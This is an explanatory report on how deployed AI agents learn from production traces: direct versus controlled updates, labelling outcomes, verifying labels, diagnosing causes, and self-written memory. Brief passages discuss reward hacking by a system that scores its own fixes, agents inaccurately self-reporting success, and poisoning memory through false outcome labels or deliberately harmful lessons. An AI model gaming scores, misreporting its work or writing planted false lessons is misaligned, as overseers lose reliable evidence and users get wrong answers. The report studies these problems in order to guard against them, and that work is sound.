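# How deployed AI agents learn from production traces: controlled and direct updates

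## Production traces and the two ways of learning from them

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools. It might look up an order, run a query or edit a file, then read the result and choose its next step. Companies run such agents in customer support, programming and data analysis, often thousands of times a day. The model keeps nothing between runs, so an agent that nobody updates will repeat its mistakes. Kang and Mikolajczyk started from this problem in their study of support agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Their baseline agent, which had no knowledge of earlier runs, succeeded in 39 of 120 runs on a set of deliberately hard employee tickets.

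A run leaves behind a production trace, the stored record of the request, the model's turns, the tool calls and their results, the final answer, and any feedback that arrives later. Engineers read traces to debug an agent. They can also use traces, or let software do so, to change how the agent behaves next time.

Agents can learn from production traces in broadly two ways. In direct learning, an update changes later behaviour without first passing a check independent of whatever wrote it. In controlled learning, the update starts as a candidate, which is a proposed change not yet in use. The candidate must pass checks on its evidence and its effect, and the team then stores it as a version they can withdraw. A gate is a test or approval that a candidate must pass before live use. Most real systems have some gates and lack others, so it is usually more useful to ask which checks a system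 applies than to classify it as direct or controlled.

### What a trace holds

*Learning agent skills from production traces* (Komma, Kim and colleagues, November 2026) describes a mistake by a retail support agent. A customer wanted to cancel order #CN-6633, placed four hours earlier for $33.00 and still marked as processing. The agent replied that cancelling was free and promised a full refund. But its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, set a $5 fee for cancelling after two hours, so the correct refund was $28.00.

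The system logged no error, and the response time was normal. The only record of the mistake was the trace, and other traces from the same week contained the same mistake. Someone who knows the policy could spot it in seconds by reading the conversation, but a monitor that counts exceptions and timeouts would not detect it.

Agents often fail this way. Microsoft's *Turn Agent Insights into Improvements* describes a similar case, in which a shopping assistant recommends a change to an order before checking whether the order is eligible for one. The conversation is wrong even though every tool call succeeds. AWS's design guidance page *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* sorts feedback into three tiers that help explain why. Action-level feedback records whether a tool call worked, task-level feedback whether the agent did the task correctly,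 and session-level feedback whether the user got what they wanted. The refund run could pass at the first tier and fail at the second. It might even look good at the third, because a customer who has just been told that cancelling is free has no reason to complain yet.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Sports Agent*, who run a sports-statistics agent at Alibaba, write the evidence from a run at time $t$ as

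$$e_t = (q_t, y_t, \tau_t),$$

where $q_t$ is the user's query, $y_t$ the answer and $\tau_t$ the trajectory between them: planning, model inference, tool calls and tool results. Nothing in the triple marks the answer as right or wrong. That judgement has to come from somewhere else, and a good deal of what follows turns on where.

One system can also use traces produced by another. Many agents emit traces in OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Microsoft's *Register an agent that runs outside Foundry* describes how the Foundry platform can observe and evaluate agents that run elsewhere if they send traces in that format.

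### Why change a deployed agent at all

The agent made the refund mistake because it failed to apply a rule that was already in its prompt. Other faults appear because the agent isn't kept up to date with changes in the world. Chen and colleagues launched their sports agent with a largely static configuration, which engineers maintained by diagnosing problems manually and occasionally refining it. Over eight weeks, the agent's weekly factual accuracy fell from 88% to 75%.

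They point to three causes. First, the questions changed. About 63% of queries needed the database during the playoffs, but 43% did in the off-season, when fans ask about trades and the draft. Second, the team added three data sources and modified more than 100 fields in six months of production, so fixed descriptions of the database began to refer to columns whose meaning had changed. Third, the model's built-in knowledge of players and standings became outdated, and switching to a newer model could make prompts and skills written for the old one work less well.

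A loss of thirteen points in eight weeks is steep, but the figure comes from one product in a field with an unusually strong seasonal cycle, and from the team that built the remedy. Chen and colleagues don't say how much each cause contributed. Some of the loss may reflect a harder mix of questions in the off-season, which is a problem for users but doesn't mean the agent got worse at the same questions. An insurance or payroll agent might decay much more slowly.

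*CARE* (2026), which studies customer-service agents in production, adds a reason that applies even when the world is stable. Training a new agent on the traces of the system it replaces leaves a gap in quality, mostly in rare situations. Once the old system is retired, it produces no more traces, so any new experience has to come from the new agent's own runs.

### What can change, and when

In *Continual learning for AI agents*, Chase (2026), the head of LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, divides an agent into three layers. The model is the trained weights. The harness is the code that drives every instance of the agent, together with the instructions and tools that always come with it. The context is the extra material, such as instructions and skills, that configures a particular instance from outside. In Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, for example, the model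 is a Claude model, the harness is the Claude Code program, and the context is a user's own instruction file and skills.

Other writers use "harness" more widely, for everything around the model that steers the agent: prompts, tools, skills, workflow and code. That is the more convenient sense, and it makes Chase's context a part of the harness. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey of the field, call roughly the same thing a scaffold and write the whole agent as

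$$\mathcal{A}_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t), \qquad \Sigma_t = (p_t, m_t, \mathcal{T}_t, g_t),$$

with $\theta_t$ for the weights and $\Sigma_t$ for the scaffold, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. They keep a separate symbol for the working state of a single run, which the agent normally discards when the task ends. An agent that corrects itself halfway through a conversation has therefore not learned anything in this sense. Learning means a change to $\theta$ or $\Sigma$ that is still there for the next customer.

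The refund mistake could in principle lead to a change in any of these places:

- Agent memory, which is text kept outside the model and given back to it in later runs. The fix here would be a note that late cancellations cost $5.
- A skill, which is a stored procedure for one kind of task that the agent loads when the task comes up. The fix would be a short procedure for cancellations: check the age of the order, work out the fee, then quote the refund.
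- The prompt or the workflow. The team could state the fee rule more prominently, or make a fee check compulsory before the agent quotes any refund.
- The code. A function could compute the refund from the order's timestamp and take the sum away from the model altogether.
- The weights, through further training on corrected cancellation conversations.

Roughly speaking, the first two belong to Chase's context layer, the next two to his harness and the last to the model. (The borders are soft. A skill that ships with every copy of an agent is part of the harness in his scheme.)

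Ren and colleagues describe scaffold updates as typically faster and easier to reverse, and weight updates as slower but more stable, with gains that spread across tasks. Training can cause catastrophic forgetting, where a model that trains on new data gets worse at things it could already do. Chase calls this an open research problem, and text edits mostly avoid it. Training data also goes stale when a new version of the model replaces the one that produced it, because the data is no longer on-policy, meaning produced by the version being trained. LangChain reports in its memory documentation that agents fairly rarely change their own weights or code and more commonly change their own prompts.

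Updates also differ in whom they affect. Chase distinguishes memory for the agent as a whole from memory for one user, team or organisation, and notes that one product can combine them.

An agent can write to its memory during a run, which LangChain calls the hot path, or a separate job can process finished runs later. Writing during the run makes the new memory available immediately, and the application can tell the user about it. But it also slows the reply, and the agent has to decide what to save while working on the customer's problem, which may make the saved memories worse. A background job avoids both problems, but someone has to decide how often it runs, and other conversations lack the new information until it has run.

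Learning during a run is usually direct, since there's rarely time to test anything in the middle of a conversation. Learning after a run can be either direct or controlled. For example, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a scheduled process called dreaming, which reviews past sessions and reorganises what an agent remembers. Developers can let it update memory automatically, which is direct learning, or review the changes before they take effect, which is controlled learning.

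### Four questions that separate direct from controlled learning

The judgment that a run succeeded can come from sources such as the user, the agent itself, a second model acting as judge, a program that checks the result, or a human expert. In the refund case, a thumbs-up from the customer would have labelled a failed run a success. An agent that grades its own work has a worse problem, because the process that made the mistake also decides whether it was a mistake. In *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent*, Melnyk and Dai (2026), who build evaluation tools at Google, never let whatever proposes a fix also score it. They do this to prevent reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what it was meant to measure. They are also cautious about their independent judge, which is still a model, and advise developers to trust the difference between two runs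 more than any single score.

A fix nearly always looks good on the example that prompted it, so the usual remedy is to test it on a held-out set, which is kept away from whatever writes the change and used only for testing. In replay, a related technique, a team runs the old and new versions on the same recorded cases and compares them. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) treats each lesson as a hypothesis and admits it to memory only after testing whether it transfers to its target, trying to falsify it, and checking that it breaks nothing else. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a weaker fallback for runs that nobody can replay, in which the system watches later executions and treats them as evidence. When Microsoft's optimiser lacks enough evidence to form separate groups of conversations, it can use the same failures to write and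 test the change. It reports that it has done so, and Microsoft warns developers not to read "evaluated" as "independently tested".

A person or a fixed numerical threshold may approve a learned change, or it may take effect without approval. Approval is separate from testing, since a person can approve an untested change, and a well-tested one can pass a threshold without human review. Provenance, the stored link from a learned change back to the traces that support it, is mainly useful for giving reviewers evidence to examine.

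Rollback means returning a live agent to an earlier version. It works only if that version still exists and someone can tell which change caused the trouble. It doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as promising a refund.

Real products combine answers to these questions in ways that don't fit neatly under either name. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes agents that learn directly, writing lessons straight into files, with an audit log of which session each memory came from and the option to restore an earlier version. This design addresses the last question well but does little to address the middle two before a memory takes effect.

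The open-source agent OpenClaw updates its long-term memory without requiring a person's approval. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* describes a nightly job that promotes short-term notes into long-term memory if they pass fixed thresholds for relevance and frequency of use. The job first removes notes from untrusted sources, and it saves the old memory file before rewriting it. The feature is now on by default, though an earlier version of the documentation described it as opt-in. The checks are independent of the model that wrote the notes, but they concern where a note came from and how often it has proved relevant. The job doesn't test whether the agent does its job better with a note than without it.

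### Other names for the same things

"Direct" and "controlled" are not standard terms. Ren and colleagues complain that vocabulary is fragmented across the field, and the wording for this distinction is even less consistent.

Sources use different terms for controlled updates. Chen and colleagues use "controlled, evidence-driven evolution", *Self-Healing Harness* uses "evidence-gated self-modification", and *When Should Agents Remember?* uses "falsification-gated self-evolution". *Position* (2026), which argues for treating every update as a decision to commit or reject, uses "governed updates". Arize's vendor guide, *Continual learning for AI agents and LLM systems*, uses "controlled, measurable updates".

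Most names for direct updates come from critics. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) calls them "loosely controlled self-revision", and Microsoft's post about the same work, also titled *SkillOpt*, calls the problem "uncontrolled skill evolution". AWS uses the term "runtime self-modification". People who sell the direct route talk about learning from every session. A phrase such as "on-the-job learning" doesn't show which approach a system takes. IBM's *ALTK Evolve* uses it for a system that mines traces for general rules and keeps only those that score well on frequency, impact and confidence.

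Ren and colleagues use "directly" to describe who makes a change to the agent, which differs from the usage in this report. They distinguish agents that "indirectly induce" improvement, by generating data for a training procedure, from agents that "directly implement" it by editing their own scaffold. An agent that rewrites its own prompt and then submits the new version to a held-out test is direct in their sense but controlled in the sense used here.

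### The case for each

The argument for direct updates is that many lessons are small, personal and obviously true. Claude Code keeps notes, which Anthropic calls auto memory, that the agent writes for itself from a user's corrections and preferences. If a programmer says she wants shorter commit messages, there is no held-out set to verify this against. She is the authority on her own preference, she wants it to apply now, and she will notice and say so if the agent records it badly. Putting each note through a test suite and an approval queue would be far more trouble than the occasional bad note.

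Testing also carries risk. Microsoft warns that evaluating a candidate runs the agent's real tools, so a test can modify a production database, incur charges or hit rate limits even if nobody adopts the change. And while a change waits in the queue, the agent keeps making the old mistake.

The Japanese retailer Rakuten says that agents using Anthropic's built-in memory made 97% fewer first-pass errors, at 27% lower cost and 34% lower latency. The claim appears in Anthropic's own announcement, which doesn't describe the tasks or how the comparison was made. It's decent evidence that a large company finds the approach useful in practice, but the figures aren't a reliable measure of the size of the effect.

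AWS takes the opposite position, that changes should be "validated before deployed, not modified at runtime". It concedes that the main attraction of runtime changes is faster feedback, but objects that the feedback is noisy and that an agent adjusting itself to noise can drift into worse behaviour. A bad update that is applied automatically also affects the entire production fleet. AWS therefore recommends testing changes offline and then releasing them gradually. Microsoft's *SkillOpt* post describes how the drift can happen. Skills that a model keeps rewriting without validation tend to grow longer, and a revision that reads sensibly can still lower performance. If that is right, having someone read the change is not a sufficient check.

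The AWS page offers an argument but no measurements. The argument seems strong for anything that many users share, but its point about the fleet doesn't apply to memory that belongs to one person, where a bad note affects only that person. The two sides therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest, and much of the disagreement is about how many users a change affects. Anthropic's memory product reflects this by letting a developer make an organisation-wide store read-only while agents write freely to individual users' stores. Arize suggests basing autonomy on reversibility and risk, with narrow, measurable changes automated more readily than changes to permissions, spending limits or weights. That rule is sensible, but it doesn't settle the harder intermediate case, where a lesson comes from one conversation and is useful only if it is applied in all the others.

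### The refund by both routes

The refund mistake falls in that middle. Suppose first that the agent learns directly:

1. The customer receives $28, complains, and a human colleague tells the agent that cancellations carry a fee.
2. The agent saves a note to memory: cancellations cost $5.
3. The next run loads the note, and the agent quotes the fee.

Saving the note in that one customer's memory does almost no good, because the next person to cancel will be somebody else. It has to go into memory that all runs share, which is the situation AWS warns about. The note in this example is also wrong. It leaves out the two-hour condition, so the agent will now charge people who change their minds after ten minutes. It's also possible that nobody complains, and the agent then either learns nothing or takes the customer's thanks as a sign that free cancellation is the right answer.

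Microsoft's Skill Optimization, the system that Komma and colleagues built, takes the same mistake through a longer path:

1. The system samples recent traces and labels each one as acceptable or in need of improvement. A model then writes lessons, each of which must quote the trace it came from.
2. From the lessons that survive, the system drafts a section on cancellation requests for a skill.
3. If the team has set up evaluation, the system scores the agent with the new skill against the current agent, on traces that the skill did not learn from.
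4. The system saves an accepted skill as a fixed version. A developer decides whether to attach it to the live agent, and can go back to the previous version later.

This route doesn't need the customer to complain, and the lesson can draw on more than one conversation because the same mistake appeared in several traces that week. The test in the third step matters more than usual here because the agent ignored the fee rule when it was already in the system prompt, so repeating it in a skill may not help.

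The longer path delays the fix. Until a developer attaches the skill, the agent may make another wrong promise at each late cancellation, and each promise the shop honours costs it $5. The shop can afford to wait, but the same delay would be much harder to defend if the agent were quoting the wrong dose of a medicine. The longer path also doesn't rule out the bad note. A skill that dropped the two-hour condition would score well on every late cancellation, and the test would expose the error only if some of the unseen traces came from customers who cancelled early.

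## Turning a trace into evidence

Both routes for learning from the refund mistake start from the same trace, which must be processed before either can use it. Turning a trace into a lesson takes five steps: recording the run, labelling its outcome, checking the label, finding the cause and writing the lesson. Each step relies on the ones before it, so even careful work in later steps may not fix an early mistake. For example, if the shop labels the refund run a success, even an excellent lesson-writer will write a lesson on how to promise free cancellation.

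### Recording the run

Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues at IBM (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, describe a failure at the first step. Their pipeline extracts short lessons from an agent's own runs. In one batch of tests, their harness set the temperature (which controls how random the output is) to zero, a value the model doesn't accept. The harness caught the resulting HTTP 400 error and discarded it, so every task "failed" after exactly one model call and the batch finished with a plausible-looking log.

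The failure labels on those runs were correct, since the agent had completed none of the tasks. But the runs contained no information about what the agent does badly, because it never got to start on them. The pipeline's extraction step asks a model for one to three lessons from every run, including failures. Jayaram and colleagues don't report any bad lessons from this batch, but correct labels would not have prevented them. Since every run broke in the same way, the lessons might even have agreed, and a system that counts how often a lesson recurs would have treated the agreement as support.

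The team now recommends that a pipeline stop visibly on any exception, require a minimum number of model calls per task, monitor the progress of long runs, and check that the memory store grows. The last check comes from another silent fault, in which one code path in IBM's assistant CUGA never called the function that writes memories. As a result, an early evaluation that found no significant benefit had tested a memory with nothing new in it.

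Counting model calls takes little effort and would catch the discarded error, but it wouldn't catch a tool that returns wrong data without an error. *RITE* (2026) studies shopping agents that encounter such faults. In one case, the agent doesn't notice that a tool has substituted a plausible but wrong product category, and it makes a wrong final recommendation as a result. In another, the agent fetches the corrupted data again and gets a good copy, but overwrites it during later reasoning. The two failures would look similar to someone who read only the final answers, even though the second agent had retrieved the correct data.

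### Labelling the outcome

The easiest source of a label is the agent itself, which normally ends a run by reporting that the task is done. If the answer rests on a misreading, the report usually does too. For example, Chen and colleagues' sports agent told a user that the basketball player Kobe Bryant had 920 career regular-season wins, which was the number its database query had returned. But the query had included 84 games in which Bryant didn't play, and the correct figure was 836. Checking the answer against the agent's own records wouldn't have caught the error, because the two matched.

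Chen and colleagues therefore count tool results and recorded instructions as evidence for a claim, and use the agent's own statements only as context. A trace can support a false claim, so they checked the Bryant answer against several online sources and found the error. Jayaram and colleagues take every success or failure label from their benchmark's evaluator, never from the model's own account. That is a good rule, but it's much easier to follow on a benchmark, which has an answer key, than in a shop.

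A correct label can also mislead when it covers only the outcome. *trajectory-judge* (2026) includes a test set of refund conversations with planted faults, including cases where the agent skips a required check. In 25 of these cases, the customer is owed the full price, so the skipped check does no visible harm. In another 25, a restocking fee applies and the refund is wrong. Similarly, if the retail agent never checks the age of an order, it will still be right about everyone who cancels within two hours. Those runs do succeed, but a system that learns from them could pick up the false rule that cancellation is always free.

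### What users' reactions leave out

Most companies have no answer key for checking an agent's work, but they can see how users respond to it. A worker keeps or edits the agent's draft, a customer complains or gives a rating, and a user returns the next week or doesn't. Companies can collect these signals at almost no cost and turn them into rewards for training, but the signals are hard to interpret, even when the user reacts strongly.

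*CARE* describes two refund conversations from Saudi Arabia on the same day in August 2026, in which the agent used the same skill. In the first, the customer was frustrated because a late courier had led to a cancelled order. The agent never stated a refund status and displayed an order from the wrong merchant. Inspectors judged that it had acted correctly, because its lookup tool had returned an empty order number at every turn and the skill therefore allowed it only to ask the customer to confirm the order. It did not guess or invent a refund. In the second, the customer named one merchant and the agent reported on a delivered order from another, which inspectors confirmed as a failure. A monitor that looked for annoyed customers or mismatched merchants could easily have flagged both conversations as failures.

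It is harder to learn from people who give no signal. The customer who was promised free cancellation may never check the amount they receive, whereas someone wrongly charged $5 will probably write in the same day. A system that learns from complaints will therefore tend to learn about errors that users notice and dislike, and could drift towards generous promises because nobody objects to them. Complaints also underrepresent people who are busy, struggle to write in the service's language, or take their business elsewhere.

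Edits have a similar bias. A worker may leave a draft unedited because it is good or because they didn't read it, and a worker in a hurry is likely to approve more drafts than a careful one. If the system counts every unedited draft as a success, the least attentive workers have the most influence on what it learns.

Measures of engagement count only the people who keep using an agent. Chen and colleagues compared a month of use of their original agent in July 2026 with a month of use of the updated agent in October. In October, the share of users who returned exactly seven days after their first visit was 2.39 times as high, and the share of sessions with at least three questions was 1.5 times as high. They warn that the upgrade may not explain the difference, because the two months fall in different phases of the sporting calendar. Longer sessions are also ambiguous, because people may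 ask a third question out of interest or because the first two answers didn't help.

How much this matters will vary between products. A company can only find out by inspecting a sample of the runs that got no reaction, which takes the human effort that implicit signals were supposed to save.

### Checking who supplied the label

Since labels come from sources of such different quality, it makes sense to store the source with the label. Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Learning by Doing*, describe how their company Zep does this in a service that compiles traces into skills. The service records the reported outcome (success, partial success, failure, abandonment or unknown) separately from its verification strength, which has three levels:

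- None, when nobody has checked the outcome.
- Self-reported, when the only verdict comes from the agent.
- Independent, when it comes from a tool, an authorised person or an external system such as a test suite.

The service sets a verdict's strength from the identity of whoever submits it and ignores any strength the submitter claims. An agent can submit only a self-report, however confident its wording. A tool or an external system has to be a registered verifier, and a person needs permission to verify outcomes. Only independently verified successes can support a new skill, although failed runs remain available for contrast. When two verdicts on the same trace conflict, the service won't automatically admit a skill from that trace. It also counts a failed attempt and its successful retry as one piece of support, so that repeated attempts at one ticket don't look like a pattern.

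These rules protect against attacks as well as honest mistakes. Chalef and colleagues list false outcomes among the threats to such a service, because someone who can mark a harmful procedure as successful can get agents to follow it.

But verification strength measures only how independent a verdict is, and an independent verdict can be wrong. Chalef and colleagues state that the service authenticates where a verdict came from but doesn't prove that it is true. A colleague with the right permission who glances at the refund conversation and ticks "resolved" would give it independent verification. A score from an outside evaluation platform could do the same, and it counts as strong once a person registers the import as a verifier. If that score came from a model judge that hadn't been given the fee policy, the wrong refund would enter the system as a well-verified success. A team that relies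 on these levels should also have experts re-check some of each verifier's verdicts to estimate how often that verifier is right.

### Finding the cause

Knowing that a run failed isn't enough to decide what to change. Microsoft's *the agent optimization loop and how we built it in foundry* describes a quick approach, in which a "reflector" model reads traces from an evaluation, identifies why the agent scored poorly and proposes targeted changes. Chen and colleagues do more work before they accept an explanation. They first establish the correct fact, then submit the same request in new sessions to see whether the error recurs. They also count a different number as a recurrence if it conflicts with that fact.

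Microsoft (2026) similarly advises developers to test a proposed fix by replaying the exact trace that failed. Chen and colleagues are a little more cautious about what repeating a run proves, since conditions in the new session may differ from the original ones.

Their diagnosis then depends on whether the relevant rule was in the model's context before it made the mistake. In the Bryant case, the context included the rule that a game counts only if the player spent time on court or recorded a core statistic, but the model's query left that condition out. Chen and colleagues recommended training examples that give the model practice in applying the rule.

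Another error looked similar but had a different cause. A user asked for the career leaders in field-goal percentage, and the agent put Daniel Gafford first at about 70.2%. The standard list requires 2,000 successful shots, but the agent's query required only 2,000 attempts. With the right threshold, Gafford drops out and DeAndre Jordan leads at 67.34%. The skill the agent had loaded explained how to calculate the percentage but omitted the eligibility rule, so the recommendation was to correct the skill.

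To test explanations like these, the system predicts the results of the original and modified queries before running them. The original must reproduce the wrong value, and the modified one must give the right one. Chen and colleagues treat even a successful comparison as only local support for the explanation, because the modification may have changed more than one thing.

They sort the causes into classes, and each class suggests a different place to make the fix. The refund column below gives a hypothetical version of the shop's mistake for each class.

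| Cause | What the diagnosis finds | The refund mistake | Where to make the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing global rule | The system prompt lacks a rule that many kinds of task need | Nothing tells the agent to check store policy before quoting a price | System prompt |
| Incomplete skill | The agent loads the right skill, but the skill omits or misstates something | The cancellation skill leaves out the fee | Content of the skill |
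| Skill not activated | A suitable skill exists, but the agent doesn't load it | The skill includes the fee, but its description mentions only returns | Description and triggers of the skill |
| Harmful skill | The loaded skill leads the agent astray | An old skill promises free cancellation for any order in processing | Structure of the skill library, for instance by retiring the skill |
| No harness edit | The agent ignored a rule it had, no usable data existed, or the evaluator contradicted the evidence | The prompt states the fee and the agent doesn't apply it | Training or execution constraints, for an ignored rule |

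The real refund mistake belongs in the last row because the $5 fee was already in the system prompt. Chen and colleagues' system would keep the case on file but wouldn't edit a prompt or skill, whereas Microsoft's Skill Optimization drafts a skill section for it. A short procedure that the agent loads when a customer asks to cancel might work where a line in a long prompt failed, but this would need to be tested. Calculating the refund in code is probably safer for a fee this simple, and Chen and colleagues would classify that as an execution constraint.

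One failure is weak evidence for a lasting change, since it may come from random variation or a fault in the data. Chen and colleagues wait until a set number of distinct cases support the same repair. For a global rule, they also require cases from several types of question. Jayaram and colleagues note that such support measures "recurrence, not correctness", so it filters out accidents but doesn't show that the repair is right.

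Sometimes an agent fails a test because the test is wrong. *GRADUS* (2026) describes an airline agent that refused to cancel a reservation because it inferred from a date that the customer had already flown. After feedback, the agent checked the flight's status, found that the airline had cancelled the flight, and completed the task correctly. Its result still disagreed with the reference answer, and the system traced the disagreement to how the task had been initialised. Without that check, a pipeline could have kept training the agent to match the wrong reference answer.

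The obvious lesson from a real failure can be wrong. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes an agent that had to assess a request to backdate a subscription refund. It read both required records, found no earlier cancellation and made no refund, but it scored zero because it closed the case as "BLOCK" when the expected label was "DEFER". Advice to investigate more thoroughly would not have addressed the error, which was the choice of label.

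### Writing the lesson

Label quality also limits what a lesson can contain. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) measured this in *Learning on the Job* by giving the same agent different grades of feedback. They work at The Memory Company, and the study uses the company's memory product, Spark.

The agent handled 97 banking tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a second model plays the customer. It had to find the bank's rules by searching about 700 policy documents. A task succeeded if the database ended in the correct state. The agent attempted each task four times, finishing one attempt at every task before starting the next round. Its model weights were frozen, and its memory started empty.

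Tablan and colleagues ran three versions of the agent. The first had no memory. The second learned after each conversation only whether it had succeeded, and the third also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. They ran all three on Mistral Large, which companies can host themselves, and only the first and third on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

| Feedback | Mistral Large, success per attempt | Never-solved tasks that Mistral then solved | Claude Sonnet 5, success per attempt |
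|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.064 | 0 of 84 | 0.248 |
| Verdict only | 0.103 | 5 of 84 | not run |
| Verdict and correction | 0.170 | 22 of 84 | 0.397 |

"Never-solved" tasks are the 84 that the agent without memory failed on all four attempts. Mistral succeeded in only 25 of 388 conversations at baseline, compared with 40 with verdicts alone (1.6 times the baseline) and 66 with corrections (2.6 times). The 95% interval for the gain from verdicts is 0.008 to 0.072, so that effect could be very small. The gain from corrections is more certain, with an interval of 0.057 to 0.157, and Sonnet's gain of 0.149 has a similar interval.

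The timing supports the idea that memory caused the improvement. On the first attempt, the three Mistral versions solved 6, 5 and 9 tasks. By the fourth, the version with verdicts solved 14 and the version with corrections solved 23, while the one without memory had stayed flat.

The benchmark's own reliability measure, pass^k, shows less. It estimates the chance that $k$ attempts at a task all succeed, so a task with $c$ successes in four attempts scores

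$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{4}{k}.$$

A task that the agent fails once and then solves three times scores 0.75 at $k=1$ and zero at $k=4$. All three Mistral versions score 0.031 at $k=4$, because learning from a failure can't raise the $k=4$ score of a task the agent has already failed.

The study's write rules are at least as useful as its headline figures. The agent can't save anything to memory during a conversation, so it can't store a confident mistake before it receives a verdict on whether it succeeded. Afterwards it writes a rule in the form "when this situation, then this action". If it succeeded, it picks the decisive action from a list of changes it made to the database, since the last message in a conversation is often a farewell. If it failed and received a correction, it must copy the correct actions and values exactly, and a program rejects the note if any are missing. If it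 failed and received only the verdict, it may write only a warning about what to avoid, because it doesn't know the right answer and its instructions forbid guessing.

In the refund example, the verdict alone would produce a warning against promising the full $33.00 to someone who cancels after four hours. The warning is true, but the agent would still have to work out the correct refund. A correction could produce a worse note, because copying values exactly would store a refund of $28.00, which is wrong for an order of any other price. Exact copying works better for the names of bank products than for amounts the agent has to calculate.

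The agent met the same 97 tasks again, so it may have merely stored answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer varies between conversations, and that the agent has to recognise when a rule applies. They also let each model read the other's finished memory. Mistral's score rose from 0.064 to 0.289 with Sonnet's notes, and Sonnet's rose from 0.248 to 0.314 with Mistral's. This shows that the notes aren't tied to one model's habits, though stored answers to the same tasks would transfer too. The study is good evidence that an agent can use feedback on situations that recur, but it doesn't measure performance on new kinds of task.

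Mistral also didn't reliably retain what it learned from corrections. After solving a task, it solved the same task on the next attempt 88% of the time with verdicts and 65% of the time with corrections. The rate without memory was as high as 61% because the agent's few successes were concentrated on easy tasks. Sonnet repeated its successes 83% of the time with corrections and 70% without memory. Each condition ran only once, so the intervals don't cover variation between runs.

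The experiment differs most from a live product in its verdicts, which Tablan and colleagues take from the benchmark's evaluator and treat as perfectly reliable. They acknowledge that real feedback can be late, missing or wrong, and leave that noise to other parts of their product. Their write rules could make a false verdict unusually persistent, because a success produces a note titled "VERIFIED RULE" that the agent must not later contradict or weaken. If a happy customer's thumbs-up counted as the verdict on the refund run, free cancellation after four hours would become a verified rule. When a later correction mentioned the fee, the agent would have to record the conflict separately and leave the rule unchanged.

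## Agents that write their own memory

Tablan and colleagues let their agent write a note only after it received a reliable verdict. Most deployed agents get no such verdict, and many write their own memory anyway. This is the most common form of direct learning, since it needs no training run, test suite or engineer.

Jayaram and colleagues give an example from watsonx Orchestrate, IBM's platform for business assistants. An assistant had to file an expense claim for a meal, and the receipt was in an image format, HEIC, that needed converting first. The assistant called the submission tool before converting the file, and ended up calling it twice. The system then learned from the run in three steps:

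1. Extraction. A model reads the finished trace and writes a few short lessons, here that the assistant should convert unsupported receipts before submitting.
2. Consolidation. The memory store groups similar lessons, and a model merges those that give the same advice.
3. Delivery. Later runs receive all of the lessons or a selection. When another employee's claim came with a TIFF receipt, the assistant received the lesson, converted the file and submitted once.

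The first claim took 13 steps and the second took 10, but the inputs differed, so the example illustrates the loop without measuring its benefit. None of the loop's three steps tests whether the lesson is true. In IBM's study, the same model runs the agent and writes and merges the lessons, so no second model checks them.

The approach goes back to two research systems. Reflexion (Shinn and colleagues, 2023) stores an agent's written reflections on each episode. ExpeL (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) draws insights from many training tasks and lets a model edit, upvote or downvote each insight. It deletes any insight whose vote count reaches zero.

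### Why small edits beat full rewrites

The simplest way to maintain such a memory is to give a model the old notes and the latest run, and ask it to rewrite the notes in full. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, describe how this can fail. They tested an earlier memory system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, on AppWorld, a benchmark where agents write code to operate simulated apps for tasks such as email, payments and shopping.

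After 60 updates, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens (roughly, pieces of words), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next update, the model rewrote the notes in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without notes. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. We can't tell from a single case how often collapse happens, but a system that rewrites all its notes after every task risks it each time.

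They also describe a slower problem, brevity bias, in which repeated optimisation makes instructions short and generic. In one earlier study of test generation, the prompts kept converging on sentences like "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected", which any competent programmer already knows.

Their own system, ACE, never asks a model to rewrite the notes. It divides the work among three roles, which can all use the same model:

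- The generator attempts the task and marks which existing notes helped or misled it.
- The reflector reads the trace and extracts lessons from what went right and wrong.
- The curator turns those lessons into a few small additions.

Ordinary code then merges the additions into the memory. Each note is a separate bullet with an identifier and two counters, one for how often the generator found it helpful and one for how often it found it harmful. A clean-up step compares the meaning of the bullets and removes near-duplicates. A bad update can still add a bad bullet, but it can't delete the few hundred others.

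With DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE raised the average of AppWorld's four scores from 42.4 to 56.1 when the agent learned only as it worked, and to 59.5 when it first practised on training tasks. ACE didn't need an answer key during learning in either case, but AppWorld still gave the agent good feedback, because code that calls the wrong function usually fails visibly.

Financial documents don't offer this. Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on FiNER, where a model labels the numbers in company filings. When ACE learned as it went without an answer key, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. On a second financial benchmark, which involves calculations, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 78.5%, also without an answer key. Small edits protect a memory against loss, but they don't stop the agent from recording false lessons.

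Occasional false lessons may be tolerable. When Zhang and colleagues told the reflector to write harmful lessons at intervals, ACE still beat the model without notes, except when the reflector wrote them at every update. An agent that keeps deriving the same false lesson by mistake is probably more worrying.

### How much to remember

Jayaram and colleagues ran a similar system on AppWorld and varied how much of its memory the agent received. With DeepSeek-V3.2, 147 practice runs produced 290 lessons, which consolidation reduced to 191 guidelines. Each guideline has a support count, the number of lessons merged into it. The counts must add up to 290, so consolidation can't drop a lesson unnoticed. Of the 191 guidelines, 144 came from a single lesson.

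They then froze the memory and tested the agent on 168 other tasks. They did the same for gpt-oss-120b, a weaker model that wrote its own guidelines.

| Model | Guidelines received | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | None | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12 | 82.7% |
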